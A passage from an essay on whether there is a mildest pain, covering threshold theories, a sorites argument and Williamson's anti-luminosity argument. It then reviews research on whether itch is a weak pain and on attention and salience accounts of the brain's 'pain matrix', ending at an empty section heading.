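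The level at which a stimulus counts as significant depends on what the stimulus means for the body at the time. Temperature alone cannot fix this level, since a warm shower hurts sunburned skin. Gray discusses "silent" nociceptors, which respond only after chemicals from inflamed tissue have activated them, and suggests that inflammation lowers the level so that even ordinary stimuli count as significant. Gray also suggests that people with pain asymbolia, who report pains they do not mind, may have an unusually high level.

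This is plausible, but the level is hard to define without mentioning pain. The level at which nociceptors start to fire is too low, because they fire before anything hurts. The level at which a stimulus does damage is too high, because a shirt can hurt sunburned skin without damaging it. And if the level is defined as the one at which a stimulus becomes painful, the theory does not explain where pain begins.

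Carrothers (2023), in *Is Pain Necessarily Unpleasant*, defends a version of the theory and runs into the same difficulty. Carrothers describes a hand in water that slowly gets hotter. At first the heat is intense but merely uncomfortable. When it becomes "excessively" intense, it also becomes unpleasant and makes the person want to pull away. The description gives no way to tell when the intensity has become excessive, other than by the pain.

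Many mild pains are not caused by an intense stimulus, which is another problem for using the theory to find a mildest pain. Gray explains the pain of an injury as a fault in damaged nociceptors, comparable to the ringing of tinnitus. A dull ache from an old injury would then be a false signal of intensity, and such a signal could presumably have any strength.

### Eighty small steps from warm to painful

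Slowly warming water raises a puzzle that does not depend on any theory of pain. Suppose an examiner touches a plate at 40.0 °C to someone's foot, lets the skin recover, then applies the plate at 40.1 °C, and so on up to 48.0 °C. The first plate is plainly warm and does not hurt, and the last one plainly hurts. There are 80 steps between them. Suppose also that the person cannot tell any plate from the next one in the series. (If people turn out to notice 0.1 °C, smaller steps would do.) The following argument then seems to show that the last plate does not hurt:

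1. The plate at 40.0 °C does not hurt.
2. If the plate at one temperature does not hurt, the plate 0.1 °C hotter, which the person cannot tell from it, does not hurt either.
3. So the plate at 48.0 °C does not hurt.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand. The conclusion is false, so something must be wrong with the second premise. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If he is right, the series has a last painless temperature, perhaps 44.3 °C, but no test could reveal it. Other philosophers think that at some temperatures there is no fact about whether the sensation is a pain, or that it is a pain only to some degree. If they are right, even someone who knew everything about the person's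 sensations could not name the mildest pain, because no sensation would be the mildest that counts as a pain.

At least two neighbouring plates must feel different, even though the person notices no difference between them. If each plate felt exactly like the next, the first would feel exactly like the last. The second premise is tempting because neighbouring plates seem to feel the same. Hardy's group counted up from their threshold in just noticeable differences, but counting up from zero this way is a problem because feelings can change by less than a just noticeable difference.

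In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson uses a series of this kind to argue that people can be in a state without being in a position to know that they are in it. Williamson's example is a person who feels cold at dawn and very gradually warms up, but the argument works in the same way for pain. Let H(t) mean that the plate at temperature t hurts, and K(t) that the person is in a position to know that it hurts. Suppose first that people can always know about their own pains:

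H(t) → K(t)

Knowledge also has to be reliable. Someone who is confident that a plate hurts would be almost as confident about a plate 0.1 °C cooler, and if that one did not hurt, the person would be right about the first plate only by luck. So

K(t) → H(t − 0.1)

The plate at 48.0 °C hurts. By the first assumption the person can know that it does, and by the second the plate at 47.9 °C hurts too. Eighty such steps lead to the false conclusion that the plate at 40.0 °C hurts. Williamson keeps the reliability requirement and rejects the assumption that people can always know about their own pains. At some temperature in the series, then, the plate hurts but the person cannot know that it does. Even careful and honest reports would therefore fail to identify the mildest pains.

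Many philosophers would resist this because there seems to be nothing more to a pain than feeling it. In *Experimental Philosophy of Pain*, Sytsma and Reuter call it the standard view that a state is a pain because of how it feels, so that having a pain and seeming to have one are the same. They quote Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1963 that any situation a person cannot distinguish from being in pain counts as being in pain.

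Putnam's principle has a false consequence when applied to plates of nearly equal temperature. If a plate at 48.0 °C hurts and the person cannot tell it from one at 47.9 °C, the principle implies that the cooler plate hurts too. Repeating this step eventually implies that a merely warm plate hurts. Putnam was arguing that there are no hallucinations of pain. The principle is safer if it covers only situations that a person could not tell apart by any means, including comparison with other plates.

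A simpler version of the reply is that felt pain is an experience, so it cannot occur without someone feeling it. That is true, but feeling a sensation differs from knowing that it is a pain. The person wearing the sock feels the seam and may still be unsure whether it hurts, and Williamson's conclusion requires only this kind of ignorance.

A stronger reply would be that the person's judgement is part of the pain, so that a sensation is a pain only if the person would judge it to be one on reflection. The pain and the judgement would then stop at the same temperature, and the person would not be right merely by luck just above it. But this implies that an animal unable to make such judgements could not be in pain, which few people would accept about a dog.

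### "I feel a pain" and "I have a pain"

Ordinary speech provides some evidence that people are less sure of faint pains than of strong ones. Kevin Reuter's 2011 study, which Sytsma and Reuter describe, starts from how people talk about colours. In good light they say a shirt is blue, and in poor light they are more likely to say it looks blue. If they are similarly cautious about faint pains, they should more often say they "feel" a slight pain and "have" a severe one.

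Reuter entered phrases such as "I feel a severe pain" and "I have a severe pain" into search engines and compared the number of results. The phrases used four adjectives for weak pains (minor, small, slight, little) and four for strong ones (severe, major, bad, big). People used "feel" slightly more often than "have" for weak pains, but used "have" three to four times as often as "feel" for strong ones.

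Sytsma and Reuter repeated the search in German and found much the same pattern. In first-person phrases, people used "feel" for 70% of small pains and 19% of big pains. For pains they described as *leicht* (slight), however, they used "have" more than twice as often as "feel".

Reuter concludes that people distinguish between how a pain appears and how it really is, and questionnaires support this. In one that Sytsma and Reuter report, 83% of people thought it possible to feel a pain as less intense than it really is. In another, 92% thought a person could have a pain and not feel it for a while. Philosophers who say the standard view is common sense therefore seem to be wrong about what most people think.

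It does not follow that felt pain can go unfelt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often speak of a pain as located in a part of the body, such as a throbbing pain in the left thigh. Someone who thinks of pain this way can sensibly say that it is still there when a painkiller has stopped them feeling it. The search results also have other possible explanations. People may say they "have" a severe pain because it resembles a medical complaint such as a fever, not because they are surer of it.

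### Fading out or switching on

Even if the word "pain" has a vague boundary, that does not settle how the sensation itself changes as it approaches that boundary. In February 2026, Vasco Grilo and Alfredo Parra argued online about whether pain changes smoothly or suddenly. They were discussing the worst pains, but the same considerations apply to the mildest.

Grilo (2026) concludes in *All pains are comparable?* that every pain is comparable in intensity with every other. Grilo uses the example of a hand in hot water, arguing that warming the water by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C could not make the pain so much worse that it was no longer comparable with the pain before. A long enough chain of such changes connects any two temperatures.

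Parra replied that a small change in a cause can produce a sudden change in an effect. Water turns to steam at its boiling point, a magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature, and a neuron either fires or does not. Pain could also depend on the overall pattern of brain activity, just as a loop of string is either knotted or not, however gradually someone moves it.

Grilo answered that the magnet does not behave as Parra described. Just below the critical temperature T꜀, the magnetism M of iron follows

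M ∝ (T꜀ − T)^0.34

so halving the distance to T꜀ leaves 79% of the magnetism, and halving it again leaves 79% of that. The magnetism falls more and more steeply and is gone at T꜀, but there is no smallest amount of it. Boiling is less favourable to Grilo, since steam at 100 °C is more than a thousand times less dense than water at 100 °C. Grilo points out that a pot of water does not boil all at once. As the share that has turned to steam goes from none to all, the average density changes smoothly. About knots, Grilo objected that the existence of sudden changes in mathematics is no evidence of sudden changes in pain.

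Grilo also said that the argument requires only that pains be comparable, not that their intensity change smoothly. A jump in intensity from 0 to 5 is still between two points on one scale. This is a fair defence of Grilo's conclusion, but it means that the conclusion does not show whether there is a mildest pain. The conclusion would hold if pain faded as magnetism does, with a definite threshold but no smallest intensity, or if it jumped from 0 to 5, making 5 the smallest intensity.

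Neurons fire all or nothing, but this does not settle whether felt pain has a smallest intensity. In van Hees and Gybels's recordings, pain depended on how fast the C fibres fired. The firing rate can rise by any amount, however small, and so can felt pain if it follows the rate. Alternatively, the brain may produce no pain until activity reaches some level, and then produce a definite amount.

The stab of pain under Hardy's lamp seems to have started suddenly, while pain in the oesophagus came on gradually. Some kinds of pain may therefore have a smallest intensity while others do not.

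Repeated ratings of stimuli close to the threshold could help to show which pains have a smallest intensity. If a pain switches on abruptly, the ratings should cluster at zero and at some higher value, whereas if it fades in, they should also spread across the range between. The experimenter would have to avoid telling volunteers where on the scale pain begins, because that instruction could itself produce a gap in the ratings.

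## Whether an itch is a very mild pain

Just below the faintest pain there may be no sensation, or there may be another sensation that becomes pain as it gets stronger. Itch is the obvious candidate for such a sensation. If the itch of a mosquito bite is a very mild pain, then itches show how slight a pain can be, and step 3 of the argument holds. If itch is instead a separate sensation that ranges from weak to strong, then a faint itch is not a faint pain.

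### The urge to scratch

Researchers define itch as an unpleasant sensation that makes a person want to scratch. *Affective touch reduces histamine evoked itch experience* uses this definition, and Fiebig and colleagues used a very similar one in their experiments on volunteers.

Defining an itch by what it makes a person want to do is useful because itches do not all feel alike. Graham, Goodell and Wolff, in *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Itch, "Itchy Skin," and Tickle Sensations*, separated two kinds. They numbed a nerve in the forearm until a pin prick still caused a quick, sharp pain but not the slower burning pain that normally follows. Hairs of the cowhage plant then produced a sharp, pricking itch. When they instead cut off the blood supply to the arm with a tight cuff for about 20 minutes, a pin prick caused only the slow burning pain, and cowhage produced a burning itch that was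 hard to locate. Their subjects called both sensations itches and wanted to scratch, and Graham and colleagues argued that the person having the sensation has to decide whether it is an itch or a pain.

An itch can also be too weak to make anyone scratch. Fiebig and colleagues had volunteers rate itch from 0 to 10, with 3 as the point at which a person would scratch. The volunteers rated pain on a separate scale, and gave a 0.5 to any sensation that was neither painful nor itchy. They were told to count a sensation as pain only if it differed from an itch, so their ratings can show whether itch and pain rise and fall together, but not whether an itch is a kind of pain.

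### The case for a single scale

The intensity theory of itch holds that the same nerve fibres produce itch when they fire slowly and pain when they fire fast. *Leaky gate model* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2017) traces this theory to work from the 1920s. The theory resembles Erb's theory that pain is too much of any sensation, but applies only to itch.

Graham and colleagues collected much of the early evidence for the view that itch is a mild pain. Titchener had explored the skin with a fine hair and found points that itched when touched lightly and hurt when pressed harder. People born unable to feel pain could not feel itch either, though they could feel touch. When surgeons cut the tract in the spinal cord that carries pain signals to the brain, itch disappeared along with pain. As a spinal anaesthetic took effect, stimuli that had been painful began to itch and then produced no sensation.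 Heat slightly too weak to hurt sometimes caused itching.

Schmelz (2021) also notes in *How Do Neurons Signal Itch?* that histamine, the chemical that makes insect bites itch, can hurt when injected into the skin at a high concentration, and that some patients with damaged pain nerves felt painful stimuli as itch.

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test, on only two subjects, with the lamp that Hardy, Wolff and Goodell had used to measure pain thresholds. On the forearm, heat began to hurt at about 190 millicalories. While cowhage was making the skin itch, the threshold fell to between 120 and 160, and it was lowest when the itch was worst. The threshold returned to its starting level when the itch paused, and fell again when the itch resumed. It did not fall in nearby skin that did not itch. Graham and colleagues inferred that cowhage was already partly activating the pain endings,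 so less heat was needed to cause pain.

Most of this evidence shows that itch and pain share nerves, which is a weaker claim than the intensity theory. Chen and Zhuo (2023) note in *Glutamate acts as a key neurotransmitter for itch* that cutting the same spinal tract also impairs the sense of temperature. Yet warmth is not considered a weak itch. In the lamp experiment, the heat may have added to a slight pain rather than to the itch, because cowhage hurts a little in many people.

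Graham and colleagues also mention three patients whose symptoms fit the theory badly. Two with a disease of the spinal cord had lost the sense of pain but could still feel touch and itch, and a third could feel pain but neither touch nor itch. If an itch were a weak pain, someone who had lost the sense of pain would probably not feel itches either.

### Speeding up and slowing down a nerve

The most direct test of the theory uses the needle from microneurography to stimulate a nerve in an awake person rather than record from it. The researcher sends small electric pulses through the needle, and the person reports what they feel. More pulses per second make the fibres near the needle fire faster. Ochoa and Torebjörk were among those who did such experiments in the 1980s.

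If the intensity theory is right, speeding up the pulses at a place in the nerve where they cause an itch should turn the itch into a pain. Slowing them down at a place where they cause pain should turn the pain into an itch. According to Schmelz, faster pulses made both itches and pains stronger but didn't turn an itch into a pain, and slower pulses made a pain weaker but never turned it into an itch. Similarly, chemicals that cause pain generally produce less pain at low concentrations, not itch. Schmelz concludes that researchers can regard the pure intensity theory as rejected.

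The evidence is stronger for pains than for itches. Pulses sent into a nerve usually cause pain and very rarely cause itch, so there have been few chances to see whether an itch would turn into a pain. But the question here is what happens to a pain as it weakens, and in the more common cases, where the pulses hurt, the sensation weakened but remained painful.

Experiments with electrodes on the surface of the skin, by contrast, seem at first to show an itch turning into a pain as the stimulus gets stronger. *Electrically Evoked Itch in Human Subjects* (Solinski and Rukwied, 2021) reviews experiments going back to 1943, when Bishop produced a pure itch with weak shocks about ten times a second. In one later study, the itch was greatest at more than 50 pulses a second and a current below 0.12 milliamps. Stronger currents often caused a tapping sensation and pain, and the itch diminished.

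However, a stronger current through the skin makes the same fibres fire faster and also reaches more fibres, including other kinds. Itch did not turn into pain when the needle experiments changed the firing rate at one place in a nerve, but it did in the skin experiments, where the set of active fibres also changed. So the difference between itch and pain may depend more on which fibres fire, or how many, than on how fast they fire.

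Whether a stimulus itches or hurts also depends on the state of the skin and the nervous system. Solinski and Rukwied describe an experiment in which a gentle alternating current ran for a minute through the skin of patients with atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. In the patches of eczema, the number of patients who felt itch rose as the current continued, reaching about half by the end. Only three felt any itch in their unaffected skin. *Nickel(II) sulphate–induced allergic contact dermatitis as experimental tool to investigate inflammatory pruritus* describes a similar result in people with an allergic rash from nickel. The current hurt in their normal skin, but 70% of them felt itch when it was applied to the rash.

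The sensation in the nickel rash was also slightly weaker, peaking at 2 out of 10 compared with 3 in normal skin, and the rash needed nearly three times as much current before the patient felt anything. A defender of the intensity theory could argue that the current may have itched there only because it had less effect. But in healthy people the burning pain from this kind of current fades over the course of a minute, and most of them do not report that it becomes an itch as it weakens. In Fiebig and colleagues' experiment, 4 of 15 volunteers felt some itch during a minute of the current, compared with 12 of 15 after the researchers had driven histamine into the skin. Some of that itch may have come from the histamine itself, which causes itching for several minutes without any current.

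### Separate fibres for itch

If firing rate does not distinguish itch from pain, the simplest alternative is that itch has its own nerve fibres. Researchers call this a labelled line, because activity in such a fibre would signal itch at any firing rate.

Schmelz, Schmidt and colleagues (1997), in *Specific C-receptors for itch in human skin*, looked for such fibres in the leg nerves of healthy volunteers. Of the 56 C fibres they recorded from, 30 responded to both pressure and heat, 13 to heat alone and 13 to neither. The researchers then used a weak current to drive histamine into the skin for 20 seconds. Eight fibres, none of them responsive to pressure, fired in step with the itch that followed.

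An earlier experiment had found no fibres specific to itch. *Discharge patterns of human C-fibers induced by itching and burning stimuli* reports 16 recordings of single fibres during an itch from histamine and then a burning pain from mustard oil. The firing rates during itch and pain overlapped, which is some evidence against the intensity theory. Every fibre in the experiment responded to pressure, which may be why the researchers missed the itch fibres that Schmelz and colleagues later found.

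Five of those eight fibres also responded to heat, so even this group was not purely for itch. And histamine is only one cause of itch. When Fiebig and colleagues injected β-alanine, an amino acid that makes skin itch, it activated all 49 pressure-sensitive C fibres they tested. These fibres also respond to painful heat. The researchers found no labelled line in people for β-alanine or for the other two itch-causing substances used in their recordings.

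The evidence for itch neurons is better in mice. Some sensory neurons in mouse skin carry a receptor called MrgprA3, and killing them reduces itch but leaves pain intact. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, normally hurts, but when researchers arranged for it to activate only these neurons, the mice scratched and showed no sign of pain. Meixiong, Dong and Weng (2020), in *Neuropathic Itch*, regard this as particularly strong evidence against the intensity theory, because even activating the neurons as strongly as possible caused only itch.

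Sun and colleagues bred mice whose MrgprA3 neurons fired in response to blue light, then shone blue light on the shaved skin at the back of the neck. One flash a second made the mice scratch but not wipe. Five flashes a second had no clear effect, but the neurons could not keep up with that rate, so this was not a fair test of strong activation.

These neurons also respond to painful stimuli, so they are not specific to itch. Fiebig and colleagues note that a single group of neurons in mice can cause either itch-like or pain-like behaviour, depending on the type of receptor that activates it. Schmelz adds that activating itch neurons briefly can make an animal pull away, whereas activating them for longer makes it scratch. The type of neuron activated therefore cannot fully explain what the animal feels.

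### How a small pain stops an itch

A painful stimulus such as capsaicin activates many pain fibres and also some of the fibres that would cause an itch by themselves, yet people usually feel only pain. According to the selectivity theory, this is because signals from the pain fibres excite neurons in the spinal cord that block the itch. An itchy stimulus activates mainly the itch fibres, so these neurons do not block the itch. Meixiong and colleagues report that mice without these neurons suffer severe itch even when nothing is irritating their skin.

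Graham and colleagues found the same kind of suppression in people. In 20 subjects, a few light pin pricks near an itch made it go away, sometimes for several minutes, although the pain of the pricks faded within 10 to 15 seconds. On the leg, pricks up to 24 centimetres from the itch also worked.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that itch is a very mild pain. If it were, adding the pain of a light prick should make the sensation slightly worse. Pain can also mask pain, but Hardy's group found this when a severe pain in one part of the body made it harder to feel a new, weak one elsewhere. Graham and colleagues' pricks were slight, and they abolished even itches from cowhage, which can be intense.

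Graham and colleagues, who believed the intensity theory, had to extend it to explain their result. They suggested that slow firing sets signals circulating in a loop in the spinal cord, and that a pin prick breaks up the loop until it can form again. On this account, an itch begins with weak activity in pain fibres but is felt as an itch only because of a special pattern in the cord. This is close to saying that itch is a different sensation from pain, produced by some of the same nerves.

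The selectivity theory can also explain why some patients feel painful stimuli as itch. Damaged pain fibres no longer suppress itch, so a stimulus that used to hurt may cause an itch instead. The damage may have uncovered an itch that the pain had been blocking, rather than weakened the pain into an itch. Schmelz notes that after shingles, too, itch may increase as the pain gets better.

### A few fibres among many

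A tiny fibre of glass wool lodged in the outer skin can also make pain fibres produce an itch. It activates one or two nerve endings while their neighbours remain silent. On the spatial contrast theory, this difference causes the itch, and the person would feel pain if all the endings in that patch of skin fired together. Schmelz (2019), in *Itch Processing in the Skin*, explains that activity in only one or two endings indicates a very small threat near the surface. Schmelz's 2021 review adds that scratching off a little skin would be a sensible way to deal with it.

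Capsaicin causes pain when researchers inject it and it spreads through the skin, but it causes itch when they put it on the tip of a cowhage hair and push the hair into the skin's surface. They heat the hair beforehand so that it no longer causes itch by itself.

Fiebig and colleagues made the same comparison with several itch-causing substances. Of 24 volunteers, 19 felt pain when the researchers injected an extract of cowhage, and 11 felt pain when they applied it with about 30 treated hairs. The average peak pain rating fell from 2.1 with the injection to 1.0 with the hairs, while the peak itch rating hardly changed (2.9 and 2.7). BAM 8-22 showed a similar pattern. With β-alanine, though, the balance between itch and pain was about the same either way, so spatial contrast cannot explain every itch.

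In its simplest form, the theory also predicts that activating a second group of fibres should turn an itch into a pain by reducing the contrast. Fiebig and colleagues cite an experiment that tried this with two itch-causing substances at once, but the itch did not turn into pain. They suggest that the two substances may have acted on the same fibres, which would not have changed the contrast much.

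The spatial contrast theory keeps part of the intensity theory, since the number of active fibres matters. The spinal anaesthetic that turned pain into itch, for example, may have left only a few fibres working. But the number of active fibres doesn't measure the amount of pain, because when only one fibre in a patch of skin fires, even very fast, the person may feel a strong itch, which on this theory is not a pain.

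Fiebig and colleagues also found that itch and pain can change independently. They hung a 1.2-kilogram weight from a padded strap around the wrist, which after about 50 minutes blocked the faster fibres in a nerve to the hand but not the C fibres. Volunteers' itch ratings for β-alanine, summed over the next five minutes, fell by half on average, from 71 to 35, while their summed pain ratings stayed at 23. In another experiment, they injected prostaglandin E2, which the body produces during inflammation, before applying cowhage. Total itch rose from 49 to 75, but total pain barely changed, from 29 to 32. If itch were a low level of pain, raising it by half should have caused pain in more people. With BAM 8-22, the same injection tended to increase the pain but not the itch.

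### The leaky gate

Sun and colleagues' experiments on the spinal cord partly fit the intensity theory, but they do not revive it. They studied a small group of neurons in mice, identified by a gene called *Grp*. All 16 of the *Grp* neurons they tested received signals directly from MrgprA3 neurons, and further tests indicated that pain fibres connected to the group too. When the researchers applied capsaicin to the sensory neurons, the *Grp* neurons fired fast. Histamine and other itch-causing chemicals made them fire slowly, even at high doses. The intensity theory would predict this difference in firing rate.

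The next experiment did not fit the intensity theory. Sun and colleagues bred mice in which only the *Grp* neurons could respond to capsaicin, and injected it into the fluid around the spinal cord in doses from 10 nanograms to 20 micrograms. They counted licking of the lower back as a sign of pain and scratching as a sign of itch. Scratching increased with the dose until it levelled off, while licking increased, peaked and then fell almost to nothing. At the highest doses the mice scratched a great deal and hardly licked. This is close to the opposite of what the intensity theory predicts, which is scratching at small doses and licking at large ones.

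Sun and colleagues traced the fall in licking to enkephalin, an opioid the body makes. When *Grp* neurons fire strongly, they cause neighbouring neurons to release enkephalin, which blocks pain signals. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, restored licking to about half its peak at a high dose of capsaicin but made no difference at a low dose. They therefore compare the *Grp* neurons to a leaky gate. Weak pain signals get through, but strong ones trigger the release of enkephalin, which shuts the gate to pain but not to itch.

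To check this, they killed more than 95% of the *Grp* neurons in other mice. These mice scratched less than normal mice when given itch-causing chemicals, as expected if the neurons help carry itch. They also wiped their cheeks more after a strong injection of capsaicin there, which could mean that the neurons normally limit pain. After an injection half as strong, they wiped about as much as normal mice.

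On this model, itch and weak pain travel through the same cells, but their signals separate afterwards, so the shared cells don't show that the two are the same thing. A drug that blocks the itch signal's receptor on the next neurons in the chain largely stopped the scratching but did not affect the licking. The licking also ended after about four minutes, while the scratching went on for more than half an hour.

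It is uncertain whether *Grp* neurons carry pain. Schmelz's 2019 review cites other work in which they were critical for itch but not for pain. In the mice that Sun and colleagues used, only some of the neurons that express the gene have the label. Licking also might not always mean that a mouse is in pain. But neither possibility supports the intensity theory. If the neurons carry only itch, they are a labelled line, and if they carry both itch and pain, strong firing still does not turn the itch into pain.

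### Scratching, and itches that are worse than pains

Itch and pain also differ in what they make people and animals do. A person pulls a hand away from something that hurts, which limits the damage. Scratching instead brings the fingernails to the itchy spot and may remove an insect or a splinter along with some skin. This is why Klein and Martínez treat an itch as a command to scratch the spot rather than protect it. In mice, the difference is regular enough that researchers use it to tell itch from pain. After an injection in the cheek, a mouse that scratches the spot probably has an itch, and one that wipes it with a forepaw is probably in pain, though some injections produce both.

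People with chronic itch describe effects on their lives that a brief pin prick does not have, which suggests that itch is not simply the lowest part of the pain scale. If it were, the worst itch would be milder than the mildest pain. *Affective touch reduces histamine evoked itch experience* gives the usual definition of chronic itch, an itch that lasts longer than six weeks, and reports that 22% of people have one at some time. Chronic itch is associated with depression and a worse quality of life. Chen and Zhuo add loss of sleep, anxiety and damaged skin.

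Chronic itch is bad partly because it lasts so long, and a slight pain that lasted for years might be just as hard to live with. So how bad chronic itch is doesn't show that a strong itch is always worse than a slight pain at any one moment. Asking people to choose between an itch and a pain would be a better comparison.

People seem to choose a mild pain over an itch when they scratch, as when they scratch a mosquito bite until it is sore. Chen and Zhuo describe the view that scratching relieves an itch by causing a small pain that suppresses it, and take this to suggest that people would rather have a mild pain than an itch. But they also note that scratching an itch is pleasant, which seriously weakens this evidence. It is much more pleasant than being scratched by somebody else, and scratching skin that doesn't itch gives no such pleasure. So a person may scratch for the pleasure and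 put up with the pain, without thinking that the itch was worse.

Pain normally limits scratching, as trigeminal trophic syndrome shows. In this condition, which can follow shingles or surgery on a nerve in the face, patients have a severe itch in skin where they can no longer feel pain. Meixiong and colleagues report that these patients scratch until the skin ulcerates. Most people stop sooner, presumably because at some point the pain outweighs the relief.

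Graham and colleagues' pin pricks would make a cleaner test. An experimenter could offer people several minutes without an itch in exchange for a few light pricks some distance from it. Few people enjoy being pricked, so anyone who accepted would be choosing a slight pain over the itch. The experimenter could then weaken the itch until people began to refuse. This would show how strong an itch must be to be as bad as the pricks, but not that the itch is a pain, since a person might also accept a pin prick to be rid of nausea, which is not a pain.

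### What remains of the mildest pain in an itch

Mild pain can still accompany an itch. People who describe a "stinging itch" may be feeling both sensations at once, and many of Fiebig and colleagues' volunteers gave ratings for both. With the cowhage hairs, the average peak rating for pain was almost exactly 1, which stood for the slightest sensation a volunteer would call a pain. A mosquito bite may therefore cause a very faint pain as well as an itch. But the bite could itch badly while the pain stayed faint, so the strength of the itch doesn't show how strong the pain is.

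The argument also allowed for sensations "barely stronger than itches". This phrase is no longer clear, because a sensation barely stronger than a weak itch is usually a slightly stronger itch. A defender of step 3 would do better to say "hardly more unpleasant than a mild itch", which doesn't specify the kind of sensation. Some pains probably fit that description, and the IASP's definition permits them.

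An itch can be unpleasant without being painful, so someone who looks for the least pain by finding the mildest unpleasant feeling in the body might find an itch instead. The sock seam is a better example for the argument because the wearer usually wants to move the sock, not to scratch the toe.

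## Attention and bodily self-care as marks of the mildest pain

Step 2 of the argument treats seizing attention and prompting care of the body, taken together, as the mark of the mildest pains. These effects could be necessary for pain, so that every pain has both however mild it is, or sufficient, so that anything with both is a pain. The argument about simple systems needs them to be sufficient, because it infers an animal's pain from its attention and self-care. If they were only necessary, an observer could rule out pain in an animal that showed neither, but could not conclude that an animal showing both was in pain.

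### Pain as interruption

Eccleston and Crombez (1999), in *Pain Demands Attention*, argue that psychologists had concentrated on what pain feels like and neglected what it interrupts. They treat attention as the selection of something to act on. In their example, a party guest is eating while listening to a friend's story when the food burns the guest's tongue. The guest stops following the story, breathes in sharply and tries to get away from the heat. The story still matters to the guest, whose attention then switches between the friend and the burn. On this account, attention and bodily self-care belong together because attending to a pain already involves an urge to escape it.

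Fairly mild pain can interrupt people when it is new. In a 1994 experiment, Crombez and colleagues asked students to judge whether noises were long (200 milliseconds) or short (100 milliseconds) and to ignore everything else. Five seconds of heat at 46 °C, not far above the usual pain threshold, made the students worse at the task, especially just after the heat began. In later experiments with painful electric pulses, the interference shrank as the students got used to the pulses but did not disappear.

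Long-lasting pains interrupt attention less reliably. Eccleston gave chronic pain patients a simple task with numbers, and those with strong or mild pain did no worse than people without pain. When the task became harder, the patients with strong pain did markedly worse than both other groups. This makes it doubtful that every pain interrupts attention, although the groups may have differed in ways other than pain. When Eccleston and Crombez wrote, nobody had varied the intensity of a pain in an experiment and measured how much it disrupted a task.

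Eccleston and Crombez also acknowledge that things other than pain interrupt people. They cite William James's example that someone waiting for a lover will hardly miss a faint tap on the window. In another of their experiments, students judged tones while receiving weak electric pulses. The experimenters had warned half of the students that very painful pulses would also come at random, although none did. The weak pulses disrupted the warned students more than the rest. A sensation can therefore take more attention because a person fears what may come, without being any more painful.

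### Pains a person can ignore

*Pain Intensity Categories*, from a research project called Welfare Footprint that estimates how long animals suffer in food production, divides pain into four levels: Annoying, Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating. Annoying Pain, the mildest, takes so little attention that an animal or person can ignore it most of the time. They still play and socialise, do demanding tasks about as well as before, and would give up very little for relief. They do not cry out, and their heart rate and hormones should not measurably change.

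Welfare Footprint capitalizes "Pain" because it uses the word for any felt negative state, including hunger, fear and boredom. The Annoying category therefore doesn't establish that bodily pains can be so slight. But many ordinary bodily pains fit the category, such as a stiff neck that a person forgets about during a conversation. If pain had to seize attention, this stiff neck would not hurt, or would hurt only when it drew the person's attention away from the conversation.

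It is unclear whether someone still feels a pain while ignoring it. In its answers to common questions, Welfare Footprint imagines an animal that has a mild itch throughout its 60-week life, or 6,720 waking hours if it is awake for 16 hours a day. Welfare Footprint suggests, as an illustration, that an individual might be aware of Annoying Pain for only a quarter of that time, or 1,680 hours. A defender of the attention mark could say that the animal feels nothing during the other 5,040 hours, so every sensation it feels has at least some of its attention.

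That defence makes the mark much weaker. People can attend to a sensation that has not seized their attention, as when a doctor asks whether a knee hurts and the patient checks and finds that it does, slightly. The defender could instead say that a pain would draw attention if nothing else were competing for it. This is probably true of most pains, but it is also true of the pressure of a chair or the hum of a refrigerator in a quiet room.

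### Brain responses to anything that stands out

Brain scans have not resolved these difficulties. Painful heat and pinpricks activate a group of brain areas, including the insula, the cingulate cortex and the areas that process touch. Many researchers called these areas the "pain matrix" and took activity in them as an objective sign that a person was in pain. If they had been right, researchers could have used a scan to determine whether a barely noticeable sensation was a pain, without anyone having to decide what to call it.

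Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues argue in *The Pain Matrix Reloaded* that most of this activity reflects salience, the power of a stimulus to stand out from its surroundings. A stimulus can stand out because it is strong or new, or because it breaks a pattern. They draw on an experiment in which people received three identical painful laser pulses, one second apart. The brain's electrical response to the first pulse was larger when the pulse hurt more. The second and third pulses hurt just as much as the first but produced a much smaller response. In other experiments the response did not shrink when the timing was irregular, so it seems to have shrunk here because the pulses were predictable.

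Novelty had the opposite effect. Legrain and colleagues aimed most of their laser pulses at one part of the left hand, but in 17% of trials they aimed an equally strong pulse at another part. These rarer pulses produced larger brain responses, even though the volunteers were trying to attend only to lights. The volunteers were also slower to respond to a light that came just afterwards.

Sounds, flashes and harmless touches activated most of the same brain areas as painful stimuli. Legrain and colleagues report that, in scans, these responses looked the same as responses to painful stimuli in the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and most of the secondary touch area. The size of the responses matched how strongly people said each stimulus caught their attention. According to *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the “pain matrix”*, which reports the scans, only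 a small part of the activity was specific to the body's senses, and harmless touch could produce that part too. Brain responses usually rise with pain, but that could be because a stronger stimulus stands out more.

These brain areas can also respond when a person shows no sign of feeling anything. Legrain and colleagues describe an experiment in which sleeping volunteers received stimuli that they found painful when awake. Seventy per cent of the stimuli did not rouse them but still produced brain responses, though weaker ones. So the brain can register that a stimulus stands out even when it has not captured attention in the sense of occupying the person's mind.

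In some experiments on salience, the supposedly painless stimuli might have hurt a little. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, avoided this problem by scanning two people who have never felt pain. Both have a mutation that disables a sodium channel in their peripheral nerves but leaves their sense of touch intact. They and four other people of similar age received 24 sharp pricks on the back of the right hand. The two groups rated the strength of the sensation almost the same (4.6 and 4.4 out of 10). The comparison group rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the two people with the mutation felt none. The brain areas usually linked to pain responded in both of them.

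Salomons and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but with two people in one group and four in the other, only a very large difference between the averages, about 2.4 standard deviations, would have been significant by the usual test. The experiment therefore does not show that the responses were equally strong. Two people are enough, however, to show that these areas can respond clearly in a person who feels no pain.

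### The search for a signal specific to pain

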